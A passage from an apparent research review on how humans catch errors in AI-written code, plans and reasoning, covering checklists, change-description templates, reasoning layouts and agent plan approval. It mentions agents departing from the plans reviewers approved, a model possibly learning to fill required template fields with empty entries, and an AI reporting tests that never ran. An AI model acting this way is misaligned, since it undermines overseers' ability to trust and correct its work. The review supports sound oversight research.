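None of these experiments varied the papers' wording, so they can't show how much plain language would have helped. But the reviewers were used to reading medical research, so difficult prose is unlikely to be the main reason they missed about 70% of the major errors. Schroter and colleagues found that reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors about a study's context. To find such an error, a reader has to know what other research has shown as well as understand each sentence.

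### How much could better understanding add?

By a rough calculation, plain wording might raise reviewers' catch rate by a ninth. This assumes that reviewers can catch an error only in a statement they have taken in, that plain wording raises the share of statements they take in from 45% to 50% (about the gain in the lawyers' recall), and that it has no other effect. Reviewers in the study by Schroter and colleagues would then have found an average of 2.9 of the nine major errors in the first paper instead of 2.6.

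The true gain could be smaller, because reviewers can reread a document instead of relying on memory. It could be larger if they used the effort they saved to check more carefully. But they might instead trust the author more. *From complexity to clarity* cites research in which people judged scientists to be more intelligent when the scientists used simple words.

How well a comprehension test can stand in for a test of error detection also depends on the type of mistake. If the shop's policy gives a limit of 14 days in one paragraph and 30 in another, a reader who understands and remembers both could catch the contradiction without outside knowledge, so a comprehension test is a reasonable substitute. It is a poor one if the policy gives 14 days throughout but the shop really allows 30, because nothing in the text reveals the mistake. Putting the shop's actual rule next to the AI's draft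 would probably help more with that kind of mistake than simplifying the draft further.

AI output may also leave less room for improvement than the contracts did, because a chatbot's everyday prose probably has fewer embedded clauses. However, a model that drafts contracts may reproduce the style of the ones it learned from. Martínez, Mollica and Gibson suspect that lawyers, too, write legalese because they copy old contracts and insert new conditions.

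The contract researchers kept the meaning the same when they simplified the text, but an AI that simplifies its own draft may drop an "unless" or change a figure. The plain version should therefore be the contract itself. If the shop's manager approves a plain summary but customers sign the original, the manager has not reviewed the terms they are agreeing to.

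## Do checklists and fixed templates help reviewers catch more errors?

A reviewer can understand every sentence of a document and still not think to check the one that is wrong. Checklists are meant to prevent this by listing what to look for, with questions such as "Does the code handle the limit itself correctly?" In most experiments they have added little, although just telling reviewers what kind of error to look for can help a great deal.

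A template is a style constraint because it makes the AI fill in fixed fields, such as what it assumed and which tests it ran, while a checklist for reviewers leaves the AI's output unchanged. The experiments below tested aids for reviewers, not templates of this kind. But they show what directs a reviewer's attention and what a reviewer can complete without checking anything, and the design of a template has to account for both.

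### Telling reviewers what to look for

In *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues asked 150 people, most of them software engineers, to review 160 lines of Java that registered users on a website. The code had two security flaws. When a database error occurred, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break.

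Some participants received no special instructions. The rest read a note that the researchers were interested in security and a definition of a security flaw. Some of this second group also received a checklist of 22 questions, based on one from a well-known security organisation, and others received a list of seven questions, all relevant to this code.

| What reviewers received | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
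|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Instruction to look for security flaws | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Instruction and 22-question checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| Instruction and 7-question checklist | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

For both flaws combined, the instruction alone raised the catch rate from 12% to 54%. The paper's headline figure, that reviewers who looked for security flaws were eight times more likely to find one, is an odds ratio. The catch rate rose more than fourfold, which is still the largest effect of any simple change to code review described so far.

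Neither checklist significantly improved on the instruction. The groups were small, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate benefit from the shorter list. But the researchers knew where the flaws were when they wrote that list, and a real checklist would rarely fit the code as well.

The participants' explanations suggest why the questions didn't help more. Many people who missed MD5 said they lacked the knowledge to recognise the problem, and one person with a checklist had considered MD5 and judged it a good choice. A question about password protection doesn't help a reviewer who answers it wrongly. Others made assumptions about code they couldn't see. One reviewer thought another part of the software might set how passwords were protected.

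Braz and colleagues did not report false alarms, so reviewers may have also complained more about harmless code as their detection improved. They also planted only security flaws. Reviewers who concentrate on security might miss more bugs of other kinds, which would matter if an AI's change contained both.

An AI could give reviewers this kind of instruction itself. Its description of a code change might begin, "This code stores passwords and writes to a log, so please check it for security flaws." Adding that sentence takes almost no effort and leaves the code unchanged.

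### Checklists for inexperienced reviewers

Checklists might be more useful to people who don't yet know how to review code. Seventy professional developers at an outsourcing company in India reviewed the same three code changes that Baum and colleagues had used. More than two thirds of them did not regularly review code. They worked with no aid, with an 18-item checklist, or with a guided version of it. The guided version highlighted one method or class at a time (a class is a unit of Java code that groups related methods). It showed the relevant questions, which the developer had to tick off before moving on.

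Most of the developers found almost no defects. They caught 12.5% of the defects in the small change, compared with 59% in the experiment by Baum and colleagues. In the large changes they caught 7.5% and 2.4%, compared with 35% in that experiment.

The guided checklist seemed to help on the small change, but the effect disappeared after the researchers adjusted for factors such as review time and stress. The plain checklist seemed to help on the harder of the two large changes, but developers found an average of only 0.24 of the 10 defects in that change, so a few extra finds could have produced the difference. The guided checklist may have done harm on the other large change. It also added about half an hour to the experiment, and the researchers suspect that its rigid sequence became a burden in a long review.

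These developers needed more basic help than a checklist can give, because they often didn't understand what the program did. They answered fewer than half of the comprehension questions about the large changes correctly.

The developers also rated how difficult each review was and how much effort they had put in. On the small change, those who reported a higher cognitive load found more defects, and there were signs of the same pattern on one of the large changes. The rating combined difficulty with effort, and people who try harder would be expected to find more defects, so the result does not necessarily contradict the idea that reviewers do better when the load is lower. Nor does it justify making output difficult to read. But it does suggest that a template shouldn't be judged by whether it makes reviewing feel easy, because reviewing also feels easy to someone who has stopped trying.

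### General questions and specific procedures

Older experiments on formal inspections also found little benefit from checklists. In *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter and Votta had 48 graduate students and 18 professional developers work in teams of three to look for faults in the requirements for a car's cruise control and a water-level monitor. Reviewers with a checklist did no better than those with only a list of fault types.

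Other teams used what the researchers called scenarios, which replaced the checklist's questions with procedures for finding particular types of fault. Both student and professional teams found more faults with scenarios. The procedures may not explain the whole improvement. Each member of a scenario team looked for different faults, while the members of the other teams all had the same job, and dividing the work could have helped by itself.

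A checklist for the shop's program might include the question "Are all limits correct?" A reviewer can glance at the code, see that it mentions €50, and answer yes. A procedure would instead have the reviewer find each limit, work out the result just below it, exactly at it and just above it, and compare all three with the shop's policy. Anyone who follows those steps will discover that the program charges €5 for shipping on a €50 order.

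A checklist can also tell people when to stop. Akinola and Osofisan (2009), in *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist-based and Ad Hoc Code Reading Techniques*, gave 20 computer science students a 156-line program with 18 planted errors. Half of the students had a checklist. The paper reports no significant difference in the share of errors found, but its statistical test compared only four team averages from each group. The students' individual scores look worse for the checklist:

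| | With a checklist (10 students) | Without one (10 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Average catch rate | 33% | 46% |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 59 minutes |
| Errors found per hour | 8.6 | 8.3 |
| Average false alarms | 2.9 | 3.0 |

A standard test on the individual catch rates gives a p-value of about 0.005, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Both groups found errors at about the same speed, but the students with the checklist stopped 17 minutes sooner. They may have felt finished once they had answered the questions. Each group had just ten students, so this is only a warning, but it applies equally to templates, which could give reviewers the same feeling.

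The evidence is mixed. Braz and colleagues cite an experiment by Oladele and Adedayo in which undergraduates with a checklist found more problems and raised half as many false alarms. They also cite one by Lanubile and Visaggio that found no difference.

A more recent experiment shows that a checklist can seem to help when it mostly makes reviewers more suspicious. Strickroth (2026), in *Evaluating the Effects of Automated Test Results, Model Solutions, and Checklists*, studied a first-year programming course in Munich where students reviewed each other's work with a checklist, automatic test results, a model solution or no help, assigned at random. On the tasks with automatic tests for correct behaviour, students with a checklist recognised 45% of the wrong programs, compared with 33% for students with no help. But they also wrongly criticised 11% of the correct programs, compared with 7%.

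Students' sensitivity (d′), their ability to tell wrong programs from correct ones, was almost the same with a checklist (1.12) as without help (1.04). None of the differences between the four kinds of help was statistically significant, and the two false-alarm rates are based on only nine false alarms. The checklist seemed to make students look for longer, with a median review time of almost five minutes, compared with under three without help.

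### When surgical checklists became compulsory

The best-known evidence for checklists comes from surgery. *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patient outcomes at eight hospitals around the world before and after staff began using a 19-item checklist. The complication rate fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, and the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. Thousands of hospitals then adopted the checklist or said they wanted to.

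Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist, starting in July 2010. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three-month periods before and after 101 hospitals introduced one, covering more than 215,000 operations. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

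The study was large enough to rule out a drop in deaths close to the near-halving in the original eight hospitals, but not a drop of up to about a fifth. The many low-risk operations in Ontario's figures, such as eye surgery, don't explain the disappointing result. Among patients who stayed in hospital, the death rate before the checklist was 1.71%, slightly higher than the rate before the checklist in the earlier study, and it fell only to 1.58%.

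One possible reason is that staff didn't use the checklist properly. Almost all the large community hospitals reported using it in 99% or 100% of operations. Leape, a Harvard researcher who wrote an editorial on the study, doubted such figures, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues point to a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed a compulsory checklist in only 39% of operations. Deaths fell there only among patients whose checklist was complete. That comparison exaggerates the benefit, though, because staff may skip the checklist in emergencies, when patients are most likely to die.

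Training may also matter. In several of the studies that found large benefits, surgical teams received extensive training along with the checklist. Ontario did not require such training, but 97 of the 101 hospitals did run an educational programme or make some other special effort to introduce the checklist.

The original study may also have overstated the checklist's benefit. Staff at the eight hospitals knew that researchers were watching, and people often work more carefully when they know they are being watched. The study had no comparison hospitals without the checklist, so other improvements during the same months could have contributed to the result.

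Randomised trials have not settled whether surgical checklists improve patient outcomes. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, describes two. In a trial with 700 patients in India, deaths fell with the checklist but the overall complication rate didn't. In a larger trial in Norway, complications fell, but the researchers left out the quarter of checklist operations in which staff hadn't followed the checklist. If those were the more difficult cases, leaving them out made the checklist look better than it was. The groups also differed in their types of surgery.

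Surgical checklists are only a loose comparison for reviewing an AI's work. They are meant to improve communication and prevent mistakes as well as catch them, and none of these studies counted how many mistakes staff noticed. Ontario's experience is most relevant to how a developer might reward a model for following a template. The province measured whether staff had used a checklist, and hospitals reported near-perfect use with little benefit to patients. A model rewarded for putting text in every field could likewise learn to fill them all in without telling the reviewer anything useful.

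### A template for an AI's change description

Suppose the shop asks an AI to add member discounts and shipping charges to its checkout, and the AI submits the second version of the program. This code has the familiar mistake at €50. It also subtracts the member discount before deciding whether shipping is free, so a member with €54 of goods pays €48.60 for them plus €5 for shipping. The shop may have meant the limit to apply to the full €54.

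The AI might describe this change as "Adds member discounts and shipping charges. All tests pass." A template could require four fields instead:

| Field | Useful entry | Error it could expose | Empty entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | "Free shipping depends on the price after the member discount." | The shop may want to use the price before the discount. | "The input data is valid." |
| What was tested | "A €20 order pays €5 for shipping. An €80 order pays nothing." | Neither test comes near the €50 limit. | "All tests pass." |
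| What was not tested | "An order of exactly €50." | The program charges shipping on it. | "Rare edge cases." |
| Riskiest lines | "`return 0 if amount > 50 else 5`, because it sets the limit for free shipping." | `>` should be `>=`. | "None. This is a small change." |

The uninformative entries are all plausible, and some may be true. A rule that checks only whether each field contains text would accept them.

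**Assumptions.** This field could help with a problem that reviewers described to Braz and colleagues. If the AI had written "The password method is fixed in this file, and nothing else changes it," reviewers wouldn't need to guess whether another part of the software controlled it. They would still have to know that MD5 is unsafe. The field also can't reveal assumptions that the AI doesn't identify, and those may be the most dangerous. A stricter version could ask the AI to quote the instruction that supports each rule in the code, or to say that there is none. In the example, the AI would have nothing to quote for applying the limit after the discount.

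The software that runs the tests should fill in the **What was tested** field, so that the AI can't report a test that never ran. Even then, reviewers may not use the results. In one task in the course Strickroth studied, some students could see the results of the tests that determined whether a program was correct, but they still recognised only 40% of the wrong programs. A failing test should therefore stop a change automatically instead of appearing in a description for a reviewer to notice.

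Students who downloaded the program files recognised 71% of the wrong programs, compared with 32% for students who didn't. Only 35 reviews came from students who downloaded the files, and those students were probably keener or more able. But it may be worth adding a button that lets reviewers run the code with their own values.

**What was not tested.** No list of untested cases can be complete, so the AI can always choose a harmless one. A procedure is harder to satisfy with an empty answer. The template could require the total just below, at and just above every limit in the code, with software running the program to get the figures. For a customer who isn't a member, the entry would look like this:

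| Price of goods | Total charged | Shop's policy |
|---|---|---|
| €49.99 | €54.99 | "Orders of €50 or more ship free." |
| €50.00 | €55.00 | "Orders of €50 or more ship free." |
| €50.01 | €50.01 | "Orders of €50 or more ship free." |

The reviewer now has the wrong total next to the rule it breaks. The policy should come directly from the shop, because the AI's summary, like a comment, could repeat the mistake in its code.

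**Riskiest lines.** This field could help or mislead reviewers the most. The large effect of the security instruction shows that reviewers find more when they know where to look. But, as with the order of files, a poor choice could direct them away from the errors. An AI usually corrects the errors it detects, so the field is most useful when the AI can identify important or uncertain lines even if it can't tell whether they are right. Developers could test this by planting errors in code and checking how often the AI's chosen lines include them. If the AI does no better than a simple rule, such as "list every line that handles money or passwords", the rule is safer because the AI can't choose what to leave out.

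A template also takes time to read, and more fields would keep reviewers from the code for longer. If they treat the completed form as the whole review, they could stop early, as the students with a checklist seem to have done. A team could reduce this risk by showing the form only after reviewers have read the code and written their first comments. Reviewers would then miss the early warning about where to look, so the team might show the riskiest lines first and the other fields later.

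An experiment on such a template should give three groups of reviewers the same faulty code with an ordinary description, a well-completed template or a template full of empty entries. A fourth group should get the ordinary description plus one sentence on what kind of error to look for. Without this group, researchers could credit the template with an improvement that a single sentence would have produced. The experiment should also include correct code to measure false alarms.

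## Does the layout of an AI's reasoning or plan help people find its errors?

Layout changes how reasoning or a plan looks without changing its content, so a better layout doesn't have to make the AI less accurate. In the main experiment on reasoning, people found more errors when the reasoning was shown as a diagram than as plain text, but the diagram came with several other aids. The evidence on plans is less encouraging. In an experiment with 248 people, those who couldn't edit an AI agent's plans were no more likely to distrust flawed plans than sound ones.

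### One problem in four layouts

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues compared four ways of showing the same solution to a grade-school maths problem. One of their problems asks for the area, in square feet, of a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. The answer is 50. Suppose an AI writes this:

> The width is 10 × 6 = 60 inches, or 60 ÷ 12 = 5 feet. The length is 20 × 6 = 120 inches, or 120 ÷ 10 = 12 feet. The area is 5 × 12 = 60 square feet.

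A foot has 12 inches, so the AI should have divided 120 by 12. Plain text like this was the first layout. The second also used words but showed one step at a time:

> Step 4 of 5: Convert the length to feet. 120 ÷ 10 = 12 feet.

The third turned the solution into something like computer code:

```
width_inches  = 10 * 6                     # 60
width_feet    = width_inches / 12          # 5
length_inches = 20 * 6                     # 120
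length_feet   = length_inches / 10         # 12
area          = width_feet * length_feet   # 60
```

The fourth was a graph, with quantities joined by the operations that connect them:

```
10 tiles --(× 6)--> 60 inches  --(÷ 12)--> 5 feet  --+

+--(×)--> 60 square feet
20 tiles --(× 6)--> 120 inches --(÷ 10)--> 12 feet --+
```

The graph puts the two conversions one above the other, so a reader can see that they don't match. A reader of the one-step version has already moved past the first conversion when the second appears.

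### More errors found, or more suspicion?

Zhou and colleagues randomly assigned each of 125 students to one of the layouts. Each student judged ten solutions of four to seven steps and had to name the faulty step in any solution they rejected.

| Layout | Correct verdicts | Faulty step located | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| One step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
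| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three new layouts did significantly better than plain text on the first two measures. They didn't differ significantly from one another in correct verdicts, and none was significantly faster than text. The paper reports the same overall test result for all three measures, which is almost certainly a copying mistake, so the comparisons between pairs of layouts are more reliable.

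The bigger problem is that 450 of the 500 solutions in the pool were wrong, as were nine of the ten that each student saw. Zhou and colleagues chose this ratio to fit nine kinds of planted error into a session of 20 to 30 minutes. But it meant that a student could score 90% by rejecting every solution, which is more than the average for any layout.

With this mix, the share of correct verdicts is mostly a catch rate:

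correct verdicts = 0.9 × catch rate + 0.1 × (1 − false alarm rate)

The false alarm rate must be between 0% and 100%, so the catch rate was between 71% and 82% for plain text and between 84% and 95% for the graph. Students therefore caught more errors with the graph, regardless of how many false alarms they raised.

They could have done so just by being more suspicious. A student who flags 75% of the wrong solutions and 40% of the correct ones scores 73.5%. A student who flags 91% of the wrong solutions and 67% of the correct ones scores 85%, although the two are about equally good at telling right from wrong (d′ is about 0.9 for both). Each layout's false alarm rate is based on only about 31 verdicts, too few to rule out greater suspicion as the explanation.

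The students' success at locating errors is better evidence, because they can't identify the faulty step through suspicion alone. The graph's advantage over text was 19 percentage points for locating errors, compared with 12 for correct verdicts. Some of the 19-point advantage could be because a step is easier to name when the screen shows it separately, but the graph probably did help students see errors.

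It is less clear that the graph itself caused the improvement. All three new layouts put the problem in a panel beside the solution, summarised its key numbers, gave each quantity its own colour and added buttons for moving through the steps. The plain text had none of these aids. The one-step layout, which kept the reasoning in words, had a gain of 7 points, compared with 12 for the graph. A fairer test would add the same aids to the plain text or remove them from the graph. Colour should also be tested separately, because highlighting can mislead reviewers.

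Even if the benefit is real, it might be smaller in ordinary review, where errors are rarer and people have less reason to keep looking. The problems were also easy for undergraduates, who only had to check the reasoning, not learn the subject.

Other evidence on layout is mixed. Lim and colleagues found that explicit plans and subproblems helped people find errors less than plainer steps did, so adding structure doesn't always help. Participants in *ReTrace* (2025) said that diagrams of a model's reasoning were easier to follow than the raw text and exposed repetition, but these are opinions. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) combines diagrams with automatic error detection and reports case studies and 16 interviews. If people find more errors with such a system, its designers will have to separate the effects of the diagrams and the detector.

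### People trusted flawed plans as much as sound ones

An AI agent can submit a plan for approval before it acts. The plan is shorter than the finished work, and the reviewer can stop a mistake before it does harm.

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people supervised an agent on six everyday tasks. The agent wrote a numbered plan, then carried it out in a simulation. About half the participants could edit the plan, and about half could correct the agent's actions as it worked. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, a very old model now, so its error rate is weak evidence about current agents. The results still show how people responded to flawed plans.

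Three of the plans were flawed. For example, one task required two currency exchanges, but its plan put both in a single main step. The agent could take only one action per main step, so it skipped one of the exchanges. A tutorial had told participants about this rule.

The table's distrust figures come from the two groups that couldn't edit plans. The last column compares people who could edit plans with those who couldn't, in cases where the agent then worked without supervision.

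| Task | Plan | People who distrusted it | Quality out of 5, before and after editing | Correct result, without and with editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 11–20% | 2.0 → 2.3–2.4 | 0% → 10% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 11–21% | 3.0 → 2.9 | 78% → 66% |
| TV repair booking | Flawed | 3–10% | 3.0 → 2.7–2.9 | 44% → 36% |
| Alarm | Sound | 3–6% | 5.0 → 4.3–4.8 | 95% → 75% |
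| Flights | Sound | 13–16% | 5.0 → 4.6–4.8 | 98% → 92% |
| Trip to Japan | Sound | 19% | 5.0 → 4.6–4.7 | 6% → 3% |

On average, people distrusted about 13% of the flawed plans and about 13% of the sound ones. Their sensitivity, the signal detection measure of how well they told the two apart, was about zero.

That is a little harsh on the participants. In the study, He and colleagues asked them whether carrying out the plan could give a correct result, and the flawed plan for the credit card payment usually did. But at least 80% of participants trusted the plan for the currency exchange, which never worked unless someone edited it.

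Editing significantly improved the plan for the currency exchange but made four of the other five significantly worse, including all three sound ones. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. They most often used the editing buttons to delete a step (394 times, compared with 183 additions and 126 splits). The agent took details such as dates and amounts from the plan's smaller steps, so people who tidied a plan may have removed something the agent needed. This is a guess, but it would explain how editing could damage a sound plan.

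Editing had a significant effect on the final result in only two tasks. It improved the result for the currency exchange and worsened it for the alarm.

### Asking questions about the plan

Many people don't change an AI's plan. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, gave 24 people a spreadsheet agent that asked questions, then proposed a plan. Only 10 changed the first plan, and only 2 edited it directly, although 14 praised the ability to edit. The finished spreadsheets were much the same as those they made with an agent that started work immediately.

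Participants answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions. In a typical session, they stated about four requirements in response to questions but fewer than one after reading the plan. The tasks were open-ended, such as making a household budget, and Kumar and colleagues planted no errors, so the study can't measure what share of errors people catch. The results do suggest that an agent unsure whether free shipping depends on the price before or after a discount should ask the shop rather than put its assumption in the plan and rely on someone to correct it.

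Another approach is to ask reviewers questions about the plan. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three plans contained a planted flaw (a wrong step, a missing step or needless steps), which the draft repeated. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind one of the plan's steps. A second group had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed, a third did both, and the rest got no extra questions.

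People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed work significantly less often than those who got the what-if question, but not significantly less often than those who got no question. Participants found the two questions together most helpful, although the combination didn't significantly improve their accuracy.

Even the assumptions result is uncertain, because a statistical model in the paper's appendix seems to reverse it. In that model, the people who looked for assumptions were the least accurate, at 33%, compared with 52% for those given no question. The model also reverses the difference between flawed and sound tasks, so the researchers may have accidentally swapped right and wrong verdicts when they built it. Until someone resolves this, the experiment is weak support for asking reviewers about assumptions.

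Some reviewers may need a prompt to read the plan. Ghosh and colleagues also watched 12 people work. Four read the plan first, five went to the draft first, and three used the plan mostly for reference. The questions led people to return to steps they had skipped.

### Steps, hierarchy and level of detail

None of these three studies varied the form of the plan. The plans in He and colleagues' study were numbered hierarchies with up to three levels, such as 2, 2.1 and 2.1.1. Ghosh and colleagues' plans had six steps, except for a four-step warm-up plan. Kumar and colleagues told their agent to write at most seven steps of one sentence each, and didn't test other limits. The studies therefore can't show whether a shorter, flatter or more detailed plan would have exposed more flaws.

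*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) did vary the display, but for actions an agent had already taken. With a wordy list of steps and summaries, people missed small errors that had large effects. With a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. This is the closest test of the assumptions field in the template described earlier, and it suggests that such a field may save time without helping people catch more errors.

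Grouping steps under headings has helped AI readers slightly. In *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* (2026), agents read a recorded demonstration of a task and then wrote their own plan. On loosely worded tasks, 90.7% of plans passed when the demonstration's steps were grouped, compared with 86.0% when they were in a flat list. This difference is tiny, since the pass rate was higher with grouping on three tasks and lower on one. On tasks with exact instructions, grouping made almost no difference. People may also find grouped steps easier to follow, but the experiment didn't test that.

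The right level of detail probably depends on what the reviewer has to decide. Suppose the shop wants to raise its prices by 5%, but a €50 gift card must still cost €50. An agent could describe its plan in three ways:

| Level of detail | Plan |
|---|---|
| Low | "Update the prices." |
| Medium | "Raise all prices by 5%, except for items on sale." |
| High | "Open the `products` table. Select rows where `on_sale` is false. Multiply `price` by 1.05. Round to two decimals. Save each row." |

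All three would raise the price of gift cards. The first gives the manager nothing to object to. The second states the rule, so a manager who remembers the gift cards can see that they aren't among the exceptions. The third contains the same rule, but the manager has to work it out from the database instructions. A plan for review should therefore include each choice the reviewer might disagree with and leave out routine operations. This argument rests on one example, but an experiment could easily test it by planting the same wrong choice at all three levels.

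Some participants in He and colleagues' study complained that the plans were too detailed, and one called the detail unnecessary as long as the job got done. But the agent needed the detail because the plan also served as its instructions. He and colleagues suggest showing reviewers a brief plan that they can expand where they want to know more. The brief version would have to come from the instructions the agent will follow, or the reviewer could approve one plan while the agent carries out another.

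Detail can also make a plan wrong. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) gives the example of a plan for finding a men's winter coat in an online sale. One step is to select a clearance filter, which the website may not have. "Find winter coats on clearance" would let the agent use whatever the site offers, and the reviewer would learn just as much about the goal.

### What a plan cannot show

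A reviewer can check whether a plan has the right steps in the right order, but some errors arise only when the agent carries out the plan. In He and colleagues' experiment, the agent produced a wrong result in 235 of the 717 runs (33%) that had a plan of the highest quality. In about half of these failures, the agent chose the right action but filled in a wrong value. In almost all the rest, it failed to produce a valid action at some step.

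In the Japan trip task, the plan was correct, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and only 6% of unsupervised runs succeeded. Even a careful reading of the plan would not have revealed this error. When people could correct the agent's actions as it worked, the success rate rose to 23%.

The plan for moving the shop's customer database can fail in the same way. Suppose the agent now has the steps in a safe order: copy the records, check that none are missing, redirect the website, then delete the old copy. While copying, the new server cuts every address to 40 characters. No records are missing, so the check passes, and the agent deletes the old copy, which had the only complete addresses.

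The manager couldn't have seen that error in the plan, because it hadn't happened yet. But the plan showed that the agent would count records without comparing their contents and would delete the old copy without asking. A better plan would have the agent compare every field and stop for approval before the deletion. Kumar and colleagues' spreadsheet agent had a button that ran only the first few steps, and 6 of the 24 participants used it.

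Agents also depart from their plans. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested three models on four sets of tasks, including web browsing and repairing software. The agents completed every checkable step of their plan, in order, in 12% to 68% of runs, depending on the model and the tasks.

Agents were less likely to follow longer plans. On software repairs, one model, Qwen3.6, followed 22% of its plans with four or five steps, but only 6% of those with eight to ten. Some of this drop is expected from the number of steps alone. If an agent had an 80% chance of following each step, it would complete a five-step plan 33% of the time and a ten-step plan 11% of the time. A departure can be sensible, as when the agent discovers that a filter doesn't exist, but the reviewer approved only the original steps.

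Oota and colleagues also built software that makes the agent follow the type of plan it has chosen. The success rate rose from 48% to 92% on simulated household tasks and from 36% to 44% on software repairs. Following the plan more closely may not explain all of this gain, because one type of plan involves trying several approaches and keeping the best.

Without such software, a person has to compare the agent's actions with its plan, and people do this poorly. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described their oversight of agents as spot-checking, and a small study in which four engineers became less attentive as a task went on. A program can make the comparison at every step and pause the agent when it departs from the approved plan, so the reviewer has to judge only the change.

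## Can short or polished output hide errors?

Short or polished output can hide errors, although the most famous psychological evidence for this has held up badly. In an experiment on AI answers, coloured highlights reduced the share of wrong answers that people caught from 72% to 55%, even though the highlights should have made checking easier. A short answer can also leave out the assumption or step that a reviewer needed to see.

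### Easy text seems slightly truer

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Some were in colours that were easy to read, such as blue and red, and others were in fainter ones, such as yellow and light blue. The students judged the faint statements true at the rate expected from guessing, and the easy-to-read ones true significantly more often. The colours were unrelated to whether the statements were true, so the students seem to have taken ease of reading as a sign of truth.

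The effect size was small (0.13). Repeating a statement increases people's belief in it more, with an effect size of about 0.5. Also, a reviewer who can look up where Osorno is has better evidence than the colour of the text.

People can learn to treat ease of reading as a sign that a statement is false rather than true. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) trained participants to do this, and the training worked better when the ease came from colour than when it came from repetition. Reviewers who regularly learn which polished outputs were wrong might also stop trusting polish, but the experiment didn't test this.

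### The Moses illusion

People might read more carefully when text is harder to read. Song and Schwarz tested this in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* (2008) with the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Most people answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's.

In the first experiment, 32 students answered the Moses question and a question with no error, which asked what country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives. The instructions warned that some questions might be faulty and told students to answer those with "can't say". Some students read the questions in black Arial and the others in a grey font that imitates handwriting. A second experiment, with 60 students, replaced the Moses question with one that asked what swallowed Joshua, though the biblical figure who was swallowed is Jonah.

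| Question and font | Noticed the false premise | Answered the sound question correctly | Both questions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moses, easy font | 1 of 17 (6%) | 15 of 17 (88%) | 47% |
| Moses, hard font | 6 of 15 (40%) | 8 of 15 (53%) | 47% |
| Joshua, easy font | 7 of 30 (23%) | 19 of 30 (63%) | 43% |
| Joshua, hard font | 12 of 30 (40%) | 15 of 30 (50%) | 45% |

The hard font helped students notice the false premise, but it also made them doubt a correct first thought. The last column, calculated from the other two, barely changes. In the first experiment, students who didn't answer the valid question correctly wrote "don't know" or named another country. Nobody called the question faulty, so these weren't strictly false alarms. Still, a reviewer who reacted this way would catch more bad work but also lose confidence in good work.

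### Hard-to-read print does not make people think harder

In the best-known study of this kind, Alter and colleagues (2007) gave 40 Princeton students three problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the tempting answer is 10. Students solved an average of 2.45 problems in a hard-to-read font and 1.90 in a normal one.

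*Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) combined that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it. Across 7,367 people, average scores were 1.42 with the hard font and 1.43 with the normal one. The original result came entirely from one problem, which only 4 of the 20 students with the normal font solved. Half of a separate sample of 300 Princeton students solved it, so the small control group had probably done unusually badly. People took slightly longer with the hard font (53 seconds compared with 50), but their scores were no better.

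*Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems* (Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich, 2020) also found no benefit from hard-to-read fonts, regardless of how good people were with numbers. *Disfluent Difficulties Are Not Desirable Difficulties* (Taylor, Sanson and colleagues) found no improvement in memory from Sans Forgetica, a hard-to-read font.

Meyer and Frederick also put the Moses question to 539 people who were waiting for fireworks in Boston. With the normal font, 69% answered "two", compared with 66% with the hard-to-read font, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Unlike Song and Schwarz, they didn't warn people about faulty questions. A hard-to-read font might still help people who are already looking for errors, as reviewers are, but the evidence for that comes from 92 students.

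So there is no good reason to make AI output ugly. The evidence for the Moses illusion is much stronger than the evidence that fonts cure it. Song and Schwarz cite experiments in which people still fell for questions that put Moses on the ark instead of Noah, even after a warning or when their task was to find the distortion. But the illusion disappears when the question names Nixon. People miss errors that closely resemble the truth, and a capable AI is probably more likely to make those than obvious ones.

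### Highlights that hid wrong answers

In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) tested a more realistic kind of polish than fonts, one that a developer might ask for. They prompted models to mark the key facts in a question, then mark where the answer used each one, so that both appeared in the same colour.

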